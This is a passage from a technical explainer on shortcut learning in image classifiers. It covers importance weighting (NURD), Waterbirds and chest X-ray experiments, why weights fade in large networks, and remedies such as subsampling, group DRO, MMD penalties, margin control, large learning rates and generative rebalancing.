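Take a balanced binary label, and let p be the probability of the more common label for every border. The correct weights are 0.5/p and 0.5/(1 − p). Their average is 1, and the average of their squares is

p · (0.5/p)² + (1 − p) · (0.5/(1 − p))² = 1/(4p(1 − p)).

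The effective sample size is therefore 4p(1 − p) times the actual sample size. At p = 0.9 this factor is 36%, so the 12,446 X-rays would count as about 4,500. At p = 0.99 it is 4%, or about 500 X-rays.

Both values of p can occur in the same data. Departments within one hospital may use different scanners and see different patients, so some borders can predict pneumonia better than the hospital's name does. The effective sample size depends on the average of 1/(4p(1 − p)) over all borders, so a few borders with extreme p can reduce it greatly. If one border in ten has p = 0.99 and the rest have p = 0.9, the effective sample size falls from 36% to 20%.

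A wider border may therefore capture more of the hospital's traces but reduce the effective number of images. Puli and colleagues also weight the held-out data in the same way and keep the version of the predictor that does best on it, so bad weights would distort model selection as well as training.

### What weighting achieved

Puli and colleagues ran the same method on the Waterbirds photographs. They split the photographs so that 90% of each kind of bird appeared on its usual background in the 3,510 training images, but only 10% did in the 400 test images. The nuisance was everything outside the central 196×196 pixels of each 224×224 image. The accuracies below are averages over ten random seeds.

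| Task and method | Original link | Weighted data | Reversed link (test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays, ERM | 89% | not reported | 37% |
| X-rays, weighted NURD | 75% | 68% | 61% |
| Birds, ERM | 91% | not reported | 66% |
| Birds, weighted NURD | 85% | 81% | 83% |
| Birds, ordinary training on balanced data | not reported | not reported | 90% |

Accuracy on the X-rays rises from well below guessing to about 61%, which is 11 points above guessing. With only 400 test images, that accuracy has a sampling error of about 2.4 points, so luck in the choice of images doesn't explain the result.

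The first and last columns mix the same kinds of images in opposite proportions, so they roughly determine the accuracy on each kind. On X-rays, ERM must be right on about 96% of the images with the usual pairing of hospital and diagnosis and on 31% of the exceptions, since 0.9 × 96 + 0.1 × 31 is about 89 and 0.1 × 96 + 0.9 × 31 is about 37. The same calculation gives 77% and 59% for NURD. On an even mixture, ERM would then score 63% and NURD would score 68%, the same as NURD's measured accuracy on weighted data. NURD's advantage therefore shrinks from 24 points when the link is fully reversed to about five points when the hospital is uninformative.

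NURD still does better on the usual pairing, so the X-ray weights did not overcorrect overall, and some reliance on the hospital remains. For birds, the corresponding accuracies are 85% and 83%, a difference too small to distinguish from noise. The remaining gap to 90% more likely comes from training on fewer effective images or from the penalty.

The X-ray experiment has no upper limit like that 90% to compare results against, because building balanced X-ray data would require knowing every factor that ties the diagnosis to the look of the image, and neither collection records them all. Puli and colleagues consider the absolute accuracy of both methods too low for clinical use. They expect larger models, more data and pretraining to raise it.

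They also tried a stronger penalty on the representation, but only on the birds and the Gaussian data. With λ = 5 instead of 1, a few seeds gave accuracy close to 50%, a representation that still depended heavily on the nuisance, or both. After they excluded seeds with a large validation loss, average accuracy was 76% on the birds and 61% on the Gaussian data, compared with 83% and 58% at λ = 1. A stronger penalty can therefore remove more of the nuisance, but it makes training unreliable.

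NURD loses little accuracy when there is nothing to correct. On bird data with no link between bird and background, and with a constant in place of the nuisance, NURD reached 88% and ERM 89%. This run doesn't show how estimating weights affects accuracy, because a constant gives every image the same weight.

### What a border can stand for

Puli and colleagues tried cutting off the border, but ERM on the cropped images got 39% on X-rays and 65% on birds, almost the same as without cropping. A network that sees only the middle of an image can still pick up the same shortcut, because a scanner changes the whole image and the water around a bird continues behind it.

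This is also why the border is useful as a nuisance. Weighting makes the label independent of the border, and therefore of anything in the middle of the image that the border determines. If noise in the border identifies the scanner, weighting also makes the label independent of the scanner's effect on how the lungs look.

But the border has to identify the hospital very well for the weighting to work. Suppose it indicates the right hospital for 80% of images, whatever the diagnosis. The probability of pneumonia given a border that looks like MIMIC is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. Weights based on 0.74 are correct for the border, but 83% of the weighted pneumonia images still come from MIMIC, compared with 90% before. A border that is right 95% of the time lowers the share to 66%, and only a perfect one lowers it to 50%. The penalty may remove some of the remaining reliance on the hospital,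 because a representation that reveals the hospital will usually share information with the border too. The imperfect border could be one reason NURD still relied on the hospital, although the experiment can't distinguish this explanation from miscalibrated weights or a weak penalty.

Other traces don't reach the edge of the image. Wang and colleagues mention a detector of collapsed lungs that owed part of its apparent success to images showing a chest drain, which came from patients already being treated. A drain inside the central region doesn't appear in the border, so weights computed from the border can't correct for it. Conversely, if the border contained real evidence of disease, weighting would treat that evidence as a nuisance.

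The exact width of the border seems to matter less. On birds, doubling it gave 81% instead of 83%. *Unlocking AI outside the training distribution* (Puli, 2024) extends the idea by making nuisances from damaged images, for example by masking the region of interest in an X-ray, shuffling patches or filtering out frequencies. The information left in the damaged image should be mostly nuisance.

### The same training for unfamiliar inputs

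The most direct comparison between a border and a recorded background comes from Zhang and Ranganath (2023), who used NURD for a different purpose in *Robustness to Spurious Correlations Improves Semantic Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They wanted a classifier to flag objects that belong to none of its classes, such as a boat in a collection of birds. Many detectors rely on the classifier's confidence to do this. If the classifier responds mostly to water, it will confidently label a boat on water a "waterbird", and the detector will miss it.

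Weighting reduces the classifier's reliance on the water, so its confidence depends more on the object. On bird photographs whose backgrounds matched the bird 70% of the time, the detection score rose from 82.1 with ERM to 86.9 with weighting. The score is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the chance, in percent, that the detector ranks a random unfamiliar image as stranger than a random familiar one. Guessing would score 50. Each figure is an average over four seeds with a standard error of about 1.6, so the gain is moderate.

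A second type of detector measures how far an image's representation lies from those of the known classes. For these detectors, Zhang and Ranganath add the joint-independence penalty. The penalty generally helped, but not on coloured digits. On photographs of faces, when the nuisance was strongly linked to the label, the results varied too much between seeds to be conclusive. They also found that a penalty with λ = 1 made the representation less predictive of the nuisance but not independent of it, which fits the X-ray results.

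On the bird images, using the outer border worked about as well as using the exact "water" or "land" label, both for detection and for classification on balanced data. Birds are an easy case because the border of the image clearly shows the background. The border of an X-ray gives less direct evidence about the scanner.

### What later work in medicine supports

The best test of weighting in medicine since then uses a nuisance that hospitals do record, the patient's sex. In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, Müller and Berens (2026) trained networks to find pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, in CheXpert images. They selected the training images so that sex matched the diagnosis in 95% of cases, then reversed the link in one of their test sets. A second task was to find drusen, small deposits under the retina, in eye scans, where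 the nuisance was an artificial filter that removed a band of spatial frequencies.

They drew images from the rare groups more often, which on average has the same effect as weighting them. With two sexes and two diagnoses, they could find the group frequencies by counting instead of estimating them with a network. They combined this rebalancing with several penalties. The most consistent was distance correlation, a measure of dependence that is zero only for independent variables. The representation is split into two parts, one for predicting the diagnosis and one for predicting the nuisance, and the penalty pushes the parts towards independence.

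The table gives AUROC on the reversed test sets. The "nuisance recovered" columns show how accurately a simple classifier could predict the nuisance from the part of the representation meant for the diagnosis. An accuracy of 50% is ideal.

| Method | Effusion, AUROC | Sex recovered | Drusen, AUROC | Filter recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 46 | 85% | 74 | 84% |
| Rebalancing | 84 | 67% | 90 | 80% |
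| Distance correlation alone | 49 | 76% | 88 | 77% |
| Rebalancing and distance correlation | 85 | 54% | 98 | 55% |

For effusion, nearly all of the improvement came from rebalancing. The penalty removed most of the remaining information about the patient's sex from the representation but barely changed the AUROC. For drusen, the penalty added eight points and reduced the standard deviation across the five training runs from 9 to nearly 0. Removing a nuisance from a representation therefore doesn't always improve prediction, and the nuisance can still be present when the AUROC is good.

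The penalty without rebalancing failed on effusion, and Zhang and Ranganath give a reason to expect this. If sex and diagnosis almost coincide in the training data, anything that predicts the diagnosis also predicts sex, so requiring independence from sex removes useful evidence. In the same benchmark, however, a penalty based on a neural estimate of mutual information reached 85 on effusion without rebalancing.

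Adding a maximum mean discrepancy penalty to rebalancing lowered the benchmark's effusion score from 84 to 77, but this is weaker evidence against such penalties than it seems. Müller and Berens use the penalty to make the distributions of the representation's two parts similar, and two variables can have the same distribution while being completely dependent. Makar and colleagues instead compare representations across nuisance values, which is a different and better-founded penalty.

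The gains also depend on how strong the link is. Müller and Berens used images of handwritten digits, with stroke thickness as the nuisance, and saw no substantial improvement over ERM until the link exceeded 85%. At 98%, the best methods gained 25 to 30 points. Results with links of 90% or 95% therefore provide little evidence about hospitals where the real link is weaker.

Wang and colleagues used the weight p(y)/p(y|z) to evaluate ordinary X-ray models instead of training new ones. Their z is a patient's risk of each diagnosis, estimated from discharge summaries written before the X-ray. They calibrated these probabilities, kept them between 0.001 and 0.999 to avoid extreme weights, and weighted 20,770 MIMIC test images so that the earlier notes no longer predicted the diagnosis. The AUROC fell for all 13 diagnoses, significantly for six. Those six had comparatively well-calibrated risk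 estimates, so Wang and colleagues suspect that poor calibration hid the effect for the other seven.

They also paired each image that showed a condition with one that did not, taken from a patient with nearly the same estimated risk. Puli and colleagues had suggested a similar method for detailed nuisances, because the label and nuisance are independent among images with the same p(y|z). With this pairing, the AUROC fell significantly for every diagnosis, including from 92 to 85 for pleural effusion and from 88 to 72 for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung).

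Shortcuts may not explain the whole drop. Pairing keeps all the patients who have the condition but only those healthy patients who looked likely to have it, whose X-rays may be harder to read. Weighting keeps the overall mix of risks unchanged, so its smaller drop is the fairer measure of what happens when the notes stop predicting the diagnosis. Even then, a medical history is not a pure nuisance like a scanner, because past illness can leave visible and relevant marks on the lungs.

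Features from large pretrained models can still reveal which hospital a medical image came from. In *With foundation-model features, aggregator complexity does not improve cross-hospital discrimination* (2026), a simple classifier using such features identified the right hospital for 91% of stomach-tissue slides, compared with 52% for always choosing the most common hospital. Subtracting each hospital's average features lowered this to 71%. A stronger correction lowered it to between 57% and 59% but did not improve the diagnosis, so the hospital information it removed had apparently not been harming the diagnosis. For brain scans, *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* (2026) cautions that "site" covers the people each centre recruited as well as its scanner and settings. Removing everything that identifies the site could therefore remove real differences between patients.

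Much recent work on scanners changes the representation and leaves the data unchanged. *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (2025) adds a loss term that favours agreement between scanners. In its basic set-up, this cut a measure of variation between scanners from 0.324 to 0.215, while the AUROC rose from 82.1 to 83.5. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) tested reweighting by estimated tissue type. The reweighting made almost no difference to robustness and lowered the classification score in 14 of 15 comparisons, each with a single seed. Those weights were not p(y)/p(y|z), so the result doesn't count against NURD's weights. However, neither study shows that weights estimated from a detailed nuisance work at the scale of current medical models.

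## Bird photographs: why weights lose their effect in large networks

A large network can often classify all its training images correctly whatever their importance weights, and the weights may then have no effect on what it learns. Researchers have studied this problem mostly on Waterbirds, the set of pasted bird photographs described earlier.

*An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) describes how the dataset was made. Its makers cut birds out of a collection of photographs labelled by species and pasted them onto landscapes from another collection. Seabirds and waterfowl count as waterbirds, and all other species count as landbirds. The water scenes show oceans and lakes, and the land scenes show bamboo and broadleaf forests. Because the makers chose every background, z is known for each image. In the test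 set, each kind of bird appears equally often on land and water, so there are enough images to measure accuracy in the groups that are rare in training.

### How a weight fades during training

Suppose each image is reduced to one number x, and there are only two training images, a waterbird at x = 1 and a landbird at x = −1. The model predicts "waterbird" when its score, wx + b, is positive. An image's margin m is its score if it shows a waterbird and the negative of its score if it shows a landbird, so a positive margin means the prediction is correct. The logistic loss is log(1 + e^(−m)), which is close to e^(−m) when m is large.

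If the waterbird now gets nine times the landbird's weight, its loss becomes about 9e^(−m), which equals e^(−(m − ln 9)). The weight therefore acts like subtracting ln 9, or about 2.2, from the waterbird's margin. Training compensates by moving the boundary between the two classes towards the landbird, until b is about ½ ln 9 = 1.1 and the boundary lies at x = −1.1/w.

But both images are already on the correct side, so a larger w always lowers the loss, and w keeps growing. The boundary is at −0.22 when w = 5, at −0.11 when w = 10 and at −0.022 when w = 50. It approaches zero, where it would be without weights. This takes a long time because w grows only as the logarithm of the number of training steps. For w to go from 5 to 10 takes about 150 times as many steps as reaching 5.

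The same thing happens with any data that a linear predictor can separate without error. Gradient descent on the logistic loss tends towards the maximum-margin classifier, the one whose smallest margin is largest relative to the size of its parameters. The positions of the training images determine this classifier, so their weights don't affect it.

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested whether ordinary networks behave like this too. They trained a convolutional network on 10,000 small photographs of cats and dogs, with one class weighted up to 256 times as heavily as the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network labelled as dogs. They found no clear relation between the weights and that number after 1,000 passes through the data. Networks with different weights agreed on 82% of test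 labels on average, compared with 78% for networks that differed only in their random starting point. The 82% comes from majority votes over nine runs, which should agree more than single runs do, but agreement this high means the weights could have had only a small effect.

The result held when they flipped 5% of the training labels, since the network could fit the wrong labels too. It also held for a language model fine-tuned to recognise paraphrases, although there the more extreme weights took over 100 passes to lose their influence. People usually fine-tune such a model for three or four passes, so the weights may still matter in normal use. Xu, Ye and Ruan later explained the effect formally in terms of margins in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (2021).

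Byrd and Lipton weighted whole classes rather than combinations of class and background, but the same argument applies to both. It may also explain why weights did help on the chest X-rays. Puli and colleagues kept the version of each network that did best on weighted held-out data, which can select a version from before the weights lost their effect.

### Memorising the exceptions

The weights' loss of effect matters because the maximum-margin classifier often relies on the background instead of the bird. To see why, suppose that 95 of 100 training images show a bird on its usual background and 5 are exceptions. Each image contains three cues of equal strength. The background indicates the right bird in the 95 usual images and the wrong one in the exceptions. The bird's shape indicates the right bird in 80% of the usual images and 80% of the exceptions. The third cue is a private detail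 found only in that image, such as a certain pattern of leaves. A network can memorise an image by attaching a parameter to its private detail.

The maximum-margin classifier gives every image a margin of at least 1 with the smallest possible sum of squared parameters. A parameter of 1 on the background is enough to give the 95 usual images that margin. In the five exceptions the background contributes −1, so each exception needs a parameter of 2 on its private detail, which adds 4 to the sum. The total is 1 + 5 × 4 = 21. A classifier that relies on shape has to memorise the 20 images with a misleading shape, for a total of 1 + 20 × 4 = 81.

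The best solution uses both cues, with a parameter of 0.80 on the background and 0.16 on the shape. The memorised details are absent from new images, so the background determines every answer and the classifier gets every new exception wrong. Weighting the exceptions changes nothing, because every image still needs a margin of at least 1, whether it counts once or nineteen times. A small model with no access to the private details can't fit every training image, so the weights still affect it. The background is uninformative in the weighted data, so the small model would use the shape and be right on 80% of both kinds of image.

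Sagawa and colleagues (2020) found the same pattern in real images. For Waterbirds, they trained classifiers on features from a fixed, pretrained network and varied the model's size by using between 1 and 10,000 random combinations of those features. For CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, they trained whole networks of different widths to recognise blond hair, with gender as the nuisance. Each image's weight was one divided by its group's share of the training data, or about 86 for a waterbird on land. These weights make all four groups count equally, so the two labels also count equally, which is not the case with weights of p(y)/p(y|z).

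| Training | Worst-group error, Waterbirds | Worst-group error, CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| ERM, all sizes | about 44% | over 50% |
| Weights, best small model | 26.6% | 25.6% |
| Weights, large models that fit all training images | 42.4% at best | over 60% |

Average error fell as the models grew, so anyone who looked only at the average would have chosen the large ones. When the researchers replaced the nuisance features with noise in a simulation with 90% usual examples, larger models no longer did worse on the worst group. Making the models larger also did no harm when the groups had equal numbers of examples.

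They also prove that a sufficiently large linear model can have a worst-group error of at least two thirds while a small weighted model's error stays below one quarter. The proof requires exceptions to be rarer than about 1 in 2,000. Exceptions are much more common than that in Waterbirds, so the experiments are better evidence for ordinary data.

Networks don't always reach this limit in practice. Müller and Berens, for example, got a large gain from rebalancing their X-rays.

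### Early stopping, regularisation and group DRO

One remedy is to stop training before the weights lose their effect. Another is to add an L2 penalty, which penalises large parameters. In the two-image example, a penalty that holds w at 5 keeps the boundary at −0.22, and a weaker one that lets w reach 10 leaves it at −0.11. The effect of a weight of nine therefore depends on the strength of the penalty. Byrd and Lipton object that the theory of weighting gives no way to choose the penalty that produces the intended effect. They also found that dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not restore the effect of the weights. Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network, restored some of it, for reasons they could not fully explain.

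On Waterbirds, the weighted models with 10,000 features had their lowest worst-group error when the L2 penalty was too strong for them to fit all the training images. The same penalty didn't help ERM, which has no image weights whose effect it could preserve. Average error was lowest with almost no penalty, so the penalty has to be chosen by worst-group error, which requires held-out images with recorded backgrounds.

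*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) gives a theoretical reason for this conflict. It measures reliance on the background by changing an image's foreground but not its background, then checking how strongly the output still varies with the original label. For regularised linear regression, it proves a trade-off between this reliance and the loss on data like the training data. Relying somewhat on the background can lower that loss, so tuning on ordinary held-out data can favour this reliance.

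Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) replaces the weighted average with the loss of the worst group,

min over f of max over g of (average loss of f in group g).

Fixed weights depend only on how common a group is, while group DRO concentrates on whichever group currently has the highest loss, which may be a common group with difficult images. But when a network fits every training image, the loss is close to zero in all groups, including the worst one. In the 2019 paper that introduced Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues found that plain group DRO fails in large networks for this reason. Adding early stopping or a stronger L2 penalty than usual raised worst-group accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points on two image tasks and one language task, and average accuracy stayed high.

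### Discarding images

Subsampling randomly removes images from the larger groups until all groups are the same size. In the example with 100 images, this leaves five usual images and five exceptions. A classifier that relies on the background still has to memorise five images, for a total of 21, while one that relies on shape now has to memorise only two, for a total of 9. The best solution puts nothing on the background and 0.55 on the shape, and is right on 80% of new images of both kinds. Subsampling works where weighting fails because it reduces the number of images that a shape-based classifier has to memorise.

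Subsampling Waterbirds to equal group sizes leaves 56 images in each of four groups, or 224 of the 4,795 training images. Sagawa and colleagues found that large models trained on this subset did about as well as or better than the best small weighted model trained on the full set, as measured on the worst group. On CelebA, subsampling kept 3.4% of the images and gave a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the small weighted model. The average errors were nearly equal, at 11.1% and 11.3%.

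The method requires a nuisance with few values, and it cuts every group to the size of the smallest. Generating new images of the rare groups would avoid discarding images from the common ones.

### Why fitting every image can rule out invariance

Perhaps some other training rule could fit every image and still ignore the background. Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022), in *Malign Overfitting*, prove that in some settings no such rule exists. Their data come from two environments. Each image is a list of d numbers,

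x = y μ_c + y θ μ_s + noise,

where y is 1 or −1, μ_c is the direction of the stable signal and μ_s is the direction of the nuisance. The number θ sets the strength and sign of the link. It is 1 in one environment and usually smaller in the other. A linear classifier with parameters w then has the error rate

Q( (w·μ_c + θ w·μ_s) / (σ‖w‖) ),

where σ is the size of the noise and Q(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds t. If w·μ_s is at least as large as w·μ_c, setting θ to −1 makes the fraction zero or negative, and the error is at least 50%.

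The theorem concerns classifiers that give every training image a margin above some fixed positive value. For suitable signal strengths and large enough d, any such classifier learned from the data has w·μ_s ≥ w·μ_c with probability at least 99%.

The proof splits w into a combination of training images and a remainder. With far more dimensions than images, the remainder is almost perpendicular to both signals, so it has little effect on new images. To reach the required margin in the first environment, the combination must include enough of that environment's images, and including them adds the nuisance direction to w. Classifiers that fit every image and ignore the nuisance exist, but the data don't contain enough information to find one.

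This shows that bad settings exist, but not that every data set is one. The result is strongest when one environment has far fewer images than the other. With equal numbers, it holds only if θ is close to zero in the second environment and the stable signal is weak compared with the nuisance.

The theorem also matters for penalties on the representation. Wald and colleagues simulated environments with 800 and 100 examples and tried five existing methods, including group DRO, invariant risk minimisation and a maximum mean discrepancy penalty. When the number of dimensions, d, was small, the methods were clearly more robust than ERM. As d grew, they all fitted the training data perfectly and their robust accuracy fell towards that of ERM.

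### Adjusting only a few parameters

Wald and colleagues avoid the problem by training in two stages. They split each environment's data in half and fit one classifier per environment on the first halves, without enforcing invariance. On the other halves they learn only two numbers, v₁ and v₂, that determine how to combine the classifiers. They apply the invariance condition only at this second stage, which has too few parameters to memorise the data.

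Suppose θ is 1 in one environment and 0.5 in the other. The two classifiers contain the stable direction equally and the nuisance direction in proportion to θ. With v₁ = −0.5 and v₂ = 1, the nuisance cancels because −0.5 × 1 + 1 × 0.5 = 0, and half of the stable signal remains.

The Waterbirds experiment penalized the classifier for missing birds of the target class more often on one background than on the other. In ordinary training, the penalty stopped working at about 1,000 features, where the classifier began to fit all the training images. In the two-stage method, the penalty reduced the difference in miss rates by a modest 20% on average, regardless of the number of features.

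*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) proposes retraining the last layer, which uses the same idea. The method trains the whole network with ERM, then freezes everything except the final linear layer and refits that layer on balanced data. A network that relies on the background may still have learned features that describe the bird, in which case only the way it combines them has to change.

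The 2020 Waterbirds experiments show that freezing the network is not enough. Those models were also linear classifiers on a frozen network. With thousands of random features, they failed on the worst group when trained with weights but succeeded when trained on subsampled data. The balanced data therefore have to consist of equally sized groups, or the last layer has to be too small or too strongly regularised to memorise its training images.

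### Makar's method: weights and a penalty on the representation

Makar and colleagues combine weights with a penalty that makes the representation look the same on both backgrounds. They measure the difference with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), the largest gap between the two groups' averages that any function ω from a chosen class can produce:

MMD = sup over ω of ( E[ω(r) | land] − E[ω(r) | water] ).

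They choose the class through a kernel, a measure of similarity that is 1 for identical representations and falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows. The squared MMD is then easy to compute from pairs of images:

MMD² = (average similarity within land) + (average similarity within water) − 2 × (average similarity between land and water).

Suppose the representation is a single number and the similarity at distance d is e^(−d²/2). If the number is 0 for every land image and 1 for every water image, the squared MMD is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.61 = 0.79. If the number is 0 for half of each group and 1 for the other half, the average similarity is 0.80 both within each group and between the groups, so the MMD is zero.

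The training objective is

Σ u_i ℓ(f(x_i), y_i) + α MMD²,

where u_i is the importance weight and α sets the strength of the penalty. The weights also enter the averages inside the MMD, so both terms refer to balanced data.

The theory assumes that the label affects the image only through some part x*, and that x* can be recovered exactly from the image. For birds, x* would be the bird without its background. The best predictor for balanced data then uses only x*, and its loss is the same whatever the link between bird and background. With unlimited data, weighting alone would therefore be enough. The Gaussian example doesn't meet the theory's assumptions, which is why balancing failed there. The penalty is meant to get closer to that best predictor with a limited number of images.

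### The structural gap and the learning gap

A predictor can do worse in use than its weighted training loss suggests, and Makar and colleagues split this difference into two parts:

(loss in use − loss on the balanced distribution) + (loss on the balanced distribution − weighted training loss).

The first bracket is the structural gap, which comes from the change in the link. That change matters to the extent that the predictor's loss on birds of the same label, such as waterbirds, differs between land and water. If the MMD is at most τ on the balanced distribution, the structural gap is at most 2τ, with one τ for each label. The proof requires the kernel's class of functions to be rich enough and the representation to determine the label exactly, so it doesn't cover noisy labels.

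The second bracket is the learning gap, which comes from having a limited sample. To bound it, Makar and colleagues consider linear predictors with parameters of total size at most A. Let Δ be the difference between the average land image and the average water image in balanced data. Let B_Δ be the largest extent of the images along Δ and B_rest their largest extent in all other directions. Without the MMD penalty, the bound on the complexity of the predictors is

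A √(B_rest² + B_Δ²) / √n,

and with the MMD held at zero it is

A B_rest / √n.

The penalty stops the predictor from using the direction that separates the backgrounds, so the predictor is less able to overfit. If images extend twice as far along Δ as in the other directions, the bound falls by a factor of √5, and a fifth as many images give the same bound. The bounds are upper limits, so the actual saving may be smaller. When the training data need weighting, the bound also grows with the largest weight.

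### Why the penalty needs the weights

Suppose 90% of the birds on water are waterbirds and 90% of those on land are landbirds. A perfect representation of the bird, 1 for a waterbird and 0 for a landbird, averages 0.9 on water and 0.1 on land. An unweighted penalty applies to this difference even though the representation ignores the background. The network can reduce the difference by representing the bird less clearly, or by using the background to offset it. For example, subtracting 0.8 from the representation of every water image makes both averages 0.1, but the representation then contains information about the background. With weights, the perfect representation averages 0.5 on both backgrounds, so there is no difference to penalize.

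Makar and colleagues prove the general version for linear predictors. When the label and nuisance are linked in the data, the best invariant predictor has an MMD above zero, so requiring a lower MMD than that predictor has rules it out.

Another way to avoid the bias is to compare representations within each label, for example waterbirds on land with waterbirds on water. This needs no weights, but each comparison has fewer images. If 10% of the images show waterbirds, a batch of 16 would include only one or two of them.

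A network can overfit the penalty by making the representations look alike on the training images but not on new ones. Makar and colleagues therefore measure the weighted MMD on held-out data, discard any model whose MMD differs significantly from zero, and choose the most accurate of the rest. This addresses part of the problem that Wald and colleagues describe, since it can reject a network that satisfies the penalty only on its training images. But with only five held-out parts, the test can easily miss a moderate dependence.

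### Results on birds and X-rays

Makar and colleagues created pictures of gulls and warblers, with 90% of each on the usual background, and tested a pretrained network on data in which the link between bird and background varied. Over 20 repetitions, weights with the MMD penalty did best, especially when the link differed greatly from the one in training. Weights with an ordinary L2 penalty were the best of the methods without MMD. The MMD penalty without weights gave a fairly robust predictor with poor accuracy, as the theory suggests.

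The MMD penalty also helped when the training pictures were balanced, although there was no shortcut to remove. This advantage disappeared when the pictures used all the available landscapes instead of a selection in which land and water were easy to tell apart. This fits the bound, in which the guaranteed benefit is largest when the backgrounds differ clearly.

For the medical task, the network had to detect pneumonia in CheXpert images, with the patient's sex as the nuisance. In the training data, 90% of the women had pneumonia and 90% of the men did not. The table shows the AUROC, averaged over five repetitions, for test data with the same link and for test data in which sex was uninformative.

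| Method | Same link | No link |
|---|---|---|
| ERM with L2 penalty | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Weights with L2 penalty | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| MMD without weights | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| MMD within each label | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Weights and MMD | 0.85 | 0.75 |

Adding the MMD penalty to the weights raised the AUROC by six points when sex was uninformative and barely lowered it when the link was unchanged. The standard errors were 0.006 and 0.019, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance.

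The comparison with ERM is less reliable. Given the proportions in the training data, a predictor that used only the patient's sex would score about 0.86 on data with the same link between sex and the label. ERM should do at least as well, but it scored 0.71, and its results varied widely between repetitions. Its networks were probably poorly trained, which would exaggerate the benefit of the weights.

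### When the bird's shape is a perfect guide

A network may rely on the background even when the shape is no longer an imperfect cue but determines the label exactly. If the shape is right in all 100 images but only a tenth as strong as the background, relying on shape alone requires a parameter of 10, which has a square of 100. Relying on the background and memorising the five exceptions still gives a sum of squared parameters of 21. In the maximum-margin solution, the background contributes 0.74 to the score and the shape 0.17, so the classifier gets every new exception wrong, although the shape alone would have classified every image correctly.

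Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) study this case in *Don't Blame Dataset Shift!*. They show that, in a linear task, the preference for large margins can make a model depend more on the shortcut than on the perfect stable feature, even when the model isn't overparameterised. The shortcut adds no information about the label here, so the model's dependence on it comes from how the network trains.

Their remedy is to aim for equal margins instead of large ones. Relying on the background raises the margin of the usual images and lowers that of the exceptions, so without memorisation the margins can be equal only if the background has no influence. The logistic loss always decreases as the margin grows. Their margin-control losses remove this incentive for ever larger margins, for example by penalising large scores. These losses don't use z, and they reduced reliance on shortcuts in several image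 and language tasks.

Equal margins protect a network less if it can memorise. In the example above, the maximum-margin solution already gives all 100 images a margin of exactly 1, because each image's private details make up any shortfall. Controlling the margins would not by itself exclude that solution.

### Large learning rates

Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, studied the learning rate, the size of each training step, which every user has to choose anyway. They trained networks on several data sets in which a simple feature usually agreed with the label and a harder one always did. In most of these experiments, they kept the learning rate constant and trained until the network fitted every training image. Higher rates consistently gave better accuracy on test data without the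 link between the simple feature and the label, up to the point where training became unstable. A larger pretrained network showed the same pattern in its worst-group accuracy on CelebA and Waterbirds.

Their explanation starts early in training, when the network has learned the background but not yet the bird. Large steps make its scores grow quickly, so it is confidently wrong on the exceptions. Suppose 5% of the images are exceptions. If the usual images have a margin of 1 and the exceptions a margin of −1, the exceptions account for 18% of the total loss. At margins of 5 and −5 they account for 98%, and the next steps mostly correct the reliance on the background. With small steps, the network can memorise the exceptions before this happens.

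Large scores therefore act like a weight on the exceptions while the network still misclassifies them, but make importance weights lose their effect once it classifies every image correctly. In the experiments, test accuracy correlated strongly with the exceptions' peak share of the loss during training. This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, and Barsbey and colleagues say a complete account is still missing.

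Their results also limit what one can conclude from the theorem on fitting every image. These networks fit every image, yet some relied on the shortcut much less than others. The theorem describes settings where the stable signal is too faint to find among many dimensions, and the stable features in these data sets may be easier to learn.

In a comparison on one type of network, high learning rates matched or beat changes to batch size, momentum, L1 and L2 penalties and two special training methods. Combining a high learning rate with some of these, such as an L2 penalty, sometimes worked even better. The comparison did not include importance weights, subsampling or group DRO, so it does not show how much using recorded backgrounds would help at a high learning rate.

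## Generated digits, birds and X-rays: randomising the nuisance with a generative model

A generative model can supply new pictures of the rare groups, so no photographs have to be discarded. In NURD's generative version, the following steps replace the weighting:

1. Fit a model of p(x|y,z) to the training data.
2. Take the label of one training example and the nuisance of another, so that the two are independent.
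3. Generate an x for that pair from the model.
4. Repeat until there is a full training set, then train the representation and predictor on it with the usual penalty. Every generated image counts once.

In the example with 100 animals, half the drawn labels are "cow" and half the backgrounds are snow, so a quarter of the generated pictures show cows on snow. Ten thousand draws give about 2,500 such pictures, compared with five real photographs. No picture has an extreme weight, and the balance can't fade during training because it is in the data rather than the loss. A network also can't fit the cows on snow by memorising five images.

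In return, the method needs a much better model than weighting, which requires only one probability per image. The generator has to model how all the pixels vary together, and a bird photograph of 224×224 pixels in three colours contains 150,528 numbers. If the generator memorises the five cows on snow, the 2,500 pictures are just copies and provide no benefit.

### Three trials

Puli and colleagues tried the method on coloured digits, birds and X-rays. The digits are handwritten 0s and 1s, each in red or green. The label matches the digit in only 75% of the images. In the 4,851 training images, colour predicts the label better, since 90% of the red images have label 0 and 90% of the green ones have label 1. The test data reverse this link. A predictor that uses only colour scores 90% on the training data and 10% on the test data. One that uses only the digit scores 75% on both, which is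 the most any predictor that ignores colour can score.

The nuisance was the image's most intense pixel, which gives the image's colour. The generator was a PixelCNN, a network that generates an image one pixel at a time. The accuracies are averages over ten seeds.

| Task and method | Original link | Generated or weighted data | Reversed link (test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, ERM | 90% | not reported | 10% |
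| Digits, generated data | 73% | 80% | 68% |
| Digits, weighted data | 75% | 74% | 75% |
| X-rays, generated data | 70% | 90% | 41% |

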